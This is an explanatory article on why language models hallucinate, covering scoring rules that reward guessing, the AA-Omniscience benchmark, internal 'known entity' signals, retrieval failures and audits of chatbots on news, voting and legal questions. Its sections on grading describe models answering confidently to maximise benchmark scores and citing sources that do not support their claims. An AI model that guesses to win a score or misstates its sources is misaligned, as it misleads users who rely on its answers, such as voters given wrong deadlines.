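Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing any of the first three would make errors more common. The fourth matters more, because many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a surname gives some clue to where a person comes from, so a guess about a birthplace is more likely to be right than a guess about a birthday. The fifth usually holds for base models, since pre-training rewards this kind of fit.

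Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound, because the theorem already allows for such examples. They probably don't help because a model learns from them how often writers admit ignorance about a subject, which has little to do with what information the model has stored.

### Why the theorem does not rule out an honest system

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. An engineer could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with the theorem because the system would imitate ordinary text very poorly, which makes δ large.

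So a model that stops making errors must depart from its training text. δ measures calibration in an unusual sense, as a match between the model's output and that text. For example, obituaries nearly always give a date of birth, so a model that declines to supply one no longer matches how obituaries read. But its stated confidence can still match how often it is right, which is the calibration users need.

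Post-training can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's confidence in multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

Missing facts are only one source of false statements. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model reads the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it does not process each letter separately. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out in its thinking and correctly counted one. Models also repeat errors from their training text, such as popular misconceptions, though post-training reduces these.

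Invented academic references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear in several places, such as a personal web page and other papers' reference lists. Few should count as facts seen once, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are poorly suited to exact lists. Interference between similar stored items, as in the superposition account, would have the same effect. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so the extra errors don't contradict it, but they mean that the share of facts seen once can't predict hallucination by itself.

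### Why guessing survives later training

A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. If a model is 60 percent sure of an answer, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores none. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining, so the best strategy is never to abstain.

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns

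0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model should abstain. For a penalty of *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). This is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

Some exams for people have penalized wrong answers, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates knew the rules before they started. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests for language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a second model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains some hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. A grader might well give an honest "I don't know" the lower score.

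Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version to release. Training can also apply the same right-or-wrong marking directly, which gives a model no incentive to abstain. When Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve recall, for example, a second model marked every answer as one or the other.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the questions of the main tests, because few developers pay much attention to separate tests of hallucination. For example, test writers could tell the model that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so it should answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident. A good model should then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise hold back.

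### What the 2026 experiments found

Kalai and colleagues first compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them how answers would be marked. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent, so o4-mini would rank first by accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8 percent of the questions, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8 percent because it declined to answer most questions.

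When both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini hardly ever abstained and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini had chosen well when to abstain. It was right on about 43 percent of the questions it first chose to answer but, judging by the change in its totals, on only about 9 percent of those it had previously abstained on and now answered.

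The second experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers a question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on four models then at or near the frontier. The models were not told how their answers would be scored. The figures below are average points per 100 questions.

| Model | No penalty, one answer | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, one answer | Penalty of 1, with check |
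|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised their scores when the scoring deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check.

Stating the rules in the question made the check worthwhile at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the gain was only 1 or 2 points, and the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

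These experiments show that accuracy scores would discourage a useful fix, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason or that new scoring rules would change what developers build. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, is more cautious about cause and effect, stating that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers sometimes accept lower accuracy for fewer errors.

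Bad incentives are also only part of the problem, because the models responded poorly to good ones. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right answer gained, its score without the check rose only from 5 to 18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often even when told the penalty. Training with such penalties might fix this, but the experiments tested only instructions.

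The stated penalty is also artificial, since hardly any user specifies that an answer must be 75 percent certain. The right threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, but overstating a lift's weight limit could be fatal. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out other ways models can express doubt, such as giving a season instead of an exact date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

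### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) puts part of this proposal into practice. The firm Artificial Analysis designed the test to measure recall and abstention together. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, and another is which county contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

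GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The tested models answer without documents or search. Their instructions encourage them to say when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

Another model sorts the replies into four groups. The right figure for coke is 24.8 million British thermal units, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three measures are

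accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it can be much higher than the share of all its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, although only 10 percent of its answers are false.

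The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, can put a model that knows less ahead of one that knows more. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and another gets 50 right and 5 wrong. The first has a net score of 36 and the second has 45.

The same thing happens with real models. On version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly.

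| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| Invented model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% | 54 |

Which of the two real models is better depends on how much harm an error does. Fable 5.1 scores higher when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but Carbon moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about half the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

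The most knowledgeable models are not the ones that best recognise what they don't know. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. At the other end of the range, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59 percent of the questions it did not get right, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra's accuracy is also close to 68 percent, it answered about 19 percent of all the questions wrongly.

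A new model can also learn more facts without becoming more reliable. On the first version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2 versus 65.4 percent), but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6 versus 63.6 percent), according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change.

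Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, was less accurate than GPT-5 at high effort (16 percent versus 39 percent) but had a lower hallucination rate (26 percent versus 81 percent).

The measures have weaknesses. A model that refused every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests, although no real model came close to refusing everything. Hallucination rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it got wrong or left unanswered. For a very knowledgeable model, these questions are mostly obscure. A fair comparison would use questions that none of the models can answer.

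The instructions also omit the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing raises the expected net score whenever a model is more than 50 percent sure, but a model told only that abstaining is better than being wrong might reasonably answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure. Some differences between models may therefore reflect how they interpret the instruction rather than how well they judge their own knowledge.

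Mainstream rankings have begun to count hallucination. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) based 10 percent of its main Intelligence Index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5 percent on avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination score is 100 percent minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets 60 percent right and abstains on the rest gains from another guess only if that guess is at least 56 percent likely to be right. This removes the reward for wild guesses on AA-Omniscience, but most of the index depends on other tests.

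### Signals inside the model

A model can abstain at the right time only if something in its calculations distinguishes facts it has stored from facts it hasn't. Researchers have found such signals. For example, Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal vectors, and it could often pick out right answers that the model never produced.

Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate features, and found signs of whether Gemma 2 models recognise a name. Some features became active for films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about, and others for those it could not.

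The researchers then found that strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model refuse questions about people whose details it could recall, while strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about people who did not exist. They had first found these features in the base model, before any training to act as an assistant, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

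Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it could not tell when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

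The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but does not know the answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model did not recall a suitable paper and named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. This suggests that the risk of an invented answer is especially high for half-familiar subjects.

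Both studies used fairly small or older models and simple questions about named things. They show that the signals exist and can affect answers, but not how reliable the signals are in the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5-mini's well-chosen abstentions are indirect evidence that later models have something similar.

Users can also ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, but a model can be well calibrated on this measure and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its users would see only false answers, and some would ignore the stated confidence.

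### Human overconfidence and confabulation

People also overestimate what they know. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When participants gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in a thousand answers, but they were wrong more than once in ten. Like the four models that lost points at high penalties, they were far too sure of answers for which an error would have carried a large penalty.

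The closest human parallel to an invented answer is confabulation, in which a person gives a false account without meaning to deceive. Doctors see it in some patients with severe memory loss, who fill the gaps with events that never happened. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues studied it in patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a chicken's claw to one man's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. His left hand then chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

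Healthy people also invent answers, especially about their own motives. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair towards the right of the display and said they chose it for its quality. Hardly anyone accepted that its position had influenced them.

Confabulation is a better word than hallucination for a model's invented answers, because the model isn't perceiving anything. But models don't confabulate in quite the same way as people. Most healthy people will invent a reason for their own behaviour much more readily than a stranger's date of birth, while language models invent birthdays, book titles and court cases about equally fluently. An unsure person may also hesitate or look uncomfortable, whereas a model's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones.

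Nobody has published AA-Omniscience scores for people, so it is unclear whether the best models are now better or worse than specialists at recognising the limits of their knowledge. A model that abstains, such as Gemini 4 Argon, may well be more careful than an average quiz player, who has good reason to guess. People do have the advantage of facing the consequences of their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that somebody who made up birthdays would soon be embarrassed and learn to stop. But a deployed model does not become more cautious with the next user after one user catches it inventing a date.

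## Does access to documents and web search fix the errors?

Looking up facts that a model never stored or cannot recall works very well for short questions with one clear answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o scored 38 percent from its weights alone, a version with web search scored 90 percent, and GPT-5 with thinking and search scored 95.1 percent, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues report in *HalluHard* (2026). A careful person with web access does about as well as GPT-5 did. Neither could score much higher, because about 3 percent of the official answers are wrong.

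Search helps much less with questions that need several documents, and with long answers in which every claim needs a source.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and the model answers from them. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, describe a case that shows how this can go wrong. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. A system that answers a question about the article, asked in Hindi, has to get through five steps:

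1. **Query.** The system turns the question into a search query. An English query will mostly find English pages. Even within one language, a change of wording can change what a search finds, as Spitz notes in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026).
2. **Ranking.** A search program scores the available documents and keeps the top few. It may put an English shipping report above the Hindi article, or its index may not include the article at all.
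3. **Reading.** The model reads the results in its context window and may take the figure from the wrong one. In an experiment in *UNREAL* (2026), similar passages picked by a search program lowered accuracy more than the same number of random passages, even though the right passage was always present.
4. **Answering.** The model may prefer a figure from its weights to the one in the article.
5. **Citing.** The model may link to a real page that doesn't contain the figure.

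Many chatbots can search again if the first results look poor, so they can sometimes recover from a bad query. But if a bad query returns a shipping report with a clear figure, the chatbot may not search again, because the result doesn't look poor.

### Why vector search misses documents

Many systems rank documents with an embedding model, which turns each document into a single vector of fixed length. The system does this in advance, then turns each new query into a vector too and calculates

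score = query vector · document vector

The retriever returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. Because words with similar meanings get similar vectors, a search for "glasses" can find a page that mentions only "spectacles".

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a search using vectors with a fixed number of dimensions can't return every possible combination of documents once the collection is large enough. To see why, suppose four documents, about Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, are each represented by a vector of two numbers. Embedding models normally give all vectors the same length, so the documents and any query are points on a circle. A search for two documents returns the two points nearest to the query.

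If each vector has two numbers and the points for four documents lie around a circle in the order Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, the two documents nearest a query are always neighbours. The search can return Ann and Ben but never Ann and Cal, because Ben or Dee will always be nearer to the query than one of them. If Ann and Cal are the two who like chess, no query vector can retrieve both documents for the question "Who likes chess?" Moving the points only changes which two of the six pairs are impossible. With three numbers per vector, the documents can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and every pair becomes possible.

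For *n* documents, Weller and colleagues' minimum number of dimensions *d*, meaning numbers per vector, is

d ≥ log(number of possible sets of *k* documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here γ is half the required gap in score between the right documents and the rest. With a million documents and a γ of 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

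The number of dimensions needed is higher than the formula's minimum. For the four people, that minimum is one, but even two are too few. However, in most of the possible sets of 1,000 documents, the documents have nothing in common, so nobody would search for them.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents about what invented people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each answered by two of the documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the right documents into their top 100, while an old method that matches keywords was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms in a version with 46 documents, the keyword method's score fell by 89 percent, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

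The theorem is sound, but it probably doesn't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, but embedding models with thousands of dimensions failed. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) likewise points out that the theory doesn't imply that LIMIT needs long vectors.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found a more likely cause in how embedding models turn questions into vectors. The researchers kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each question, a query vector that would retrieve as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the right documents, while the ones that embedding models produced rarely retrieved more than 50 percent.

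Extra training didn't solve the problem. One model learned to answer every LIMIT question in its training set but found only 6.8 percent of the right documents for new questions about the same 46 documents. A model that keeps a separate vector for every token found 99.8 percent. So the main difficulty in practice seems to be turning a question into the right single vector, and better methods could make this easier without longer vectors.

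A language model can also check the results of a vector search. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly. Many systems therefore use a fast search to make a long list of documents and a slower model to re-rank it, but re-ranking can't recover a document that the search left out.

### Questions that need several documents

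Finding one relevant passage is much easier than finding all of them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. The researchers split the articles into 6,296 passages and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten passages contained at least one of the required facts for 82 percent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 percent.

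Much of this gap arises because a search has to find every fact needed. If it finds each fact half the time, it will find both of two facts a quarter of the time and all of four facts one time in sixteen.

The researchers then tested three models on 50 of the questions. Each model got either the top ten passages or a text of about 241,000 characters that contained all the necessary articles and 20 others.

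| Model | Right answers with top ten passages | Right answers with long text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

This comparison favours the long text, because the researchers made sure it contained the evidence. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore doesn't show that long texts beat search in general. The results do suggest that these models can usually combine facts from several articles if they have them. With search, GPT-5 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly, although the search had found all the facts for only 28 percent, so it presumably guessed some answers or recalled them from training.

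Cutting documents into passages causes another problem, because a passage may not show which document it comes from. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions that identified a research paper only by its first author or a few words of its title. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 when it could read the 11 papers whole and 0.57 with the best version of the search over the same papers. The other four models also did better with whole papers, though there were only 38 answerable questions.

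### Long texts in the context window

If all the documents fit in the context window, the model doesn't need to search for them, but it still has to find the relevant sentence. Researchers usually test this by hiding one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking the model about it. The needle is easy to find when the question repeats words from it, because the model's attention can match them.

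The *NoLiMa* test (2025) removes most of this overlap. In an example that Banerjee and colleagues took from it, a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish and connect this with a sentence that mentions neither. GPT-4o, one of the better models in the original study, scored 99.3 percent on short texts but 69.7 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens.

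Small models still do very poorly at this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of context and 17.2 percent with 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering test, its score fell only from 86.4 to 77 percent over the same range.

Larger models from 2025 and 2026 do much better. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked questions that required combining the two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly at every length tested, up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens).

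A harder version used NoLiMa's method of building long texts from books. The texts included one sentence like the one about Stuart and another that supplied the missing general knowledge, and models had to cite both. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5 at least 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 65 percent of the time and the supporting one only 21 percent. But a model that can already recall what is in brandade doesn't need the supporting sentence, so omitting it may be a citation error rather than a reading error.

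The researchers also tested whether models would follow supporting sentences that contradicted general knowledge. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, dropped only from 79 to 72 percent correct, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 28 to 8 percent.

A person would need about eleven hours to read a million characters, and most would probably have forgotten one remark about Stuart's diet by the end. Searching the text for "brandade" wouldn't help. The best models are far faster than people at this kind of task and very likely more accurate.

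### What search does to long answers

HalluHard is closer to ordinary use. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. For each of the first three fields, the researchers used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims per answer. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, they instead counted answers containing any invented package, function or similar detail.

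These rates are shares of all the claims or answers checked, so they aren't comparable with the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search:

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
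| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models but slightly raised the rate for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate on law ranged from 26 to 34 percent depending on how long the researchers let it think, and more thinking didn't consistently help.

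Search was much better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On the questions about research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, these figures fell from 38.6 to 7 percent and from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open the PDF files that contain most papers. Claude may have improved more because it cited more encyclopaedia pages, which are easier to read.

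An unsupported claim may still be true, because a model can write something correct from its weights and cite a paper that doesn't support it. The rates without search are also unusually high because the instructions required sources, so the models had to recall references from memory. The automatic judge also makes errors, and it agreed with human markers on 87.9 percent of decisions about content. Still, two students needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims by hand, and few users will spend that long on ten answers. Both models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

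### Finding the right news story

News is a good test of search because a model can't have stored events that happened after its training. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The scores were 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 95 percent for Grok 4, 93.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85 percent for GPT-5 and 69 percent for the older GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the most accurate.

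In a separate comparison, the chatbots got 89 to 97 percent right with search and 51 to 61 percent without. Even without search, they scored well above the 20 percent expected from blind guessing among five options, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The options also helped when the chatbots could search. Average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions.

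Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types, which fall into four groups:

| Kind of error | What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Source choice | The chatbot used a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
| Reading and use | The chatbot misread the source, mixed up names or dates, or overrode the evidence | 19.3% |
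| Format | The scoring software could not read the answer | 9.2% |

All three models assigned the same type to only 54.5 percent of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Some errors of source choice may not be false statements. For example, a chatbot that gives 10 to 12 percent for Indian sailors reports a published figure and is wrong only because the question was about the figure in the Hindi article.

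Errors of this kind were especially common in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Because the models write fluent Hindi, Suzgun and colleagues think the main cause is that search engines index Hindi pages less well. Publishers can also block AI companies from their sites. Claude never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 almost never did, so both had to find the same facts elsewhere.

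Users can also cause errors by misremembering a story. When the researchers slightly changed a fact in the question, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Search could have corrected these mistakes, but a chatbot that assumes the question is accurate may look only for pages that fit it.

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that search is the main weakness, whereas in HalluHard most of the remaining errors were claims that didn't match their sources. The difference probably comes from the tasks. The answer to a news question is a single detail, which is easy to copy once the chatbot has the right article. A long answer about a research paper contains many claims, and the model can write most of them without looking at the paper.

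### Audits of everyday products

Chatbots do worse when journalists grade their full answers than when they take multiple-choice tests. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. These results are consistent with the high scores on BBC questions, because a full answer can be correct on the main point but lack a source or include a misleading detail.

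Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day to test whether they stay accurate over time (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*). For its first report on the results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions after ten weeks of testing, using five criteria: accuracy, sources, timeliness, consistency and balance. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. But some gave outdated rules as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such errors are easy to make with search, because a page that is out of date or covers only England can look like a perfect match.

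Mistakes about voting rules can do more direct harm. McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven products before the November midterms for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of McQue's report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9 percent of the answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

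Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

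An outside audit of this kind can rarely show why an answer was wrong. The auditors see the reply and its links but not everything the search returned, so they often can't tell a bad search from a misread page. Developers can also change a product, so a score from October may not describe the same chatbot in December. Auditors choose their questions for importance or difficulty, so an error rate of 14 percent doesn't mean 14 percent of the answers ordinary voters received were wrong. To find out whether voters are better informed when they use chatbots, researchers would have to compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise use, such as a search engine or a phone call to the election office.

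### Legal research and invented cases

Legal research tools should be a favourable case for retrieval, because they search databases of real judgments. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tested tools are now more than two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. As in HalluHard, which took most of its legal questions from this study, access to real documents reduced unsupported statements but didn't eliminate them.

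Lawyers have also cited nonexistent cases in court filings. In the best-known example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars in 2023 for a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT, which at the time normally answered from its weights alone. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide that involved material invented by AI.

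That count doesn't measure how often AI tools invent cases. It leaves out any invented cases the courts missed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. It may also have grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers now check more carefully.

Search should prevent most citations of invented cases, since a lawyer or a chatbot can quickly check whether a case exists. It is less effective against citations of real cases that don't support the argument, because a judge has to read the decision to discover the mistake.

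## Can a model learn a new fact after training?

In July 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami after two seasons at Paris Saint-Germain. A language model whose training text ended that spring will name the Paris club as his team if it answers without a search. If a user tells the model about the move, it will name the right club for the rest of that conversation, but it will name the Paris club again in the next one.

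The correction existed only as text in the context window, so it is lost once that text is gone, unless the software has saved it elsewhere.

### Training cut-offs and fixed weights

A model's training text ends at a date called its training cut-off. Developers then need time to train and test the model, so it is usually months out of date when it is released. Its knowledge of events shortly before the cut-off is also thinner, because people keep writing about an event for years and the training text includes only what they wrote before that date.

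Developers could let a model keep training on its conversations, but users normally share one set of weights. One user's mistake, lie or private information could then turn up in answers to everyone else. Separate weights for each user would avoid this but cost much more to store and run. Any update can also damage what the model learned earlier, so developers would have to retest the model after each one.

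### Further training on new facts

The obvious way to add facts to the weights is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. The researchers counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on other questions.

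The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple formula accounted for 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy:

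accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 percent. Learning the unknown half as well lowers this to 36.4 percent. Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown. In that case, accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6 percent if training stopped early and 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data.

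Stopping training early therefore protects old facts, but mostly because the model hasn't yet learned the new ones, so it doesn't help someone who wants to teach the model those new facts.

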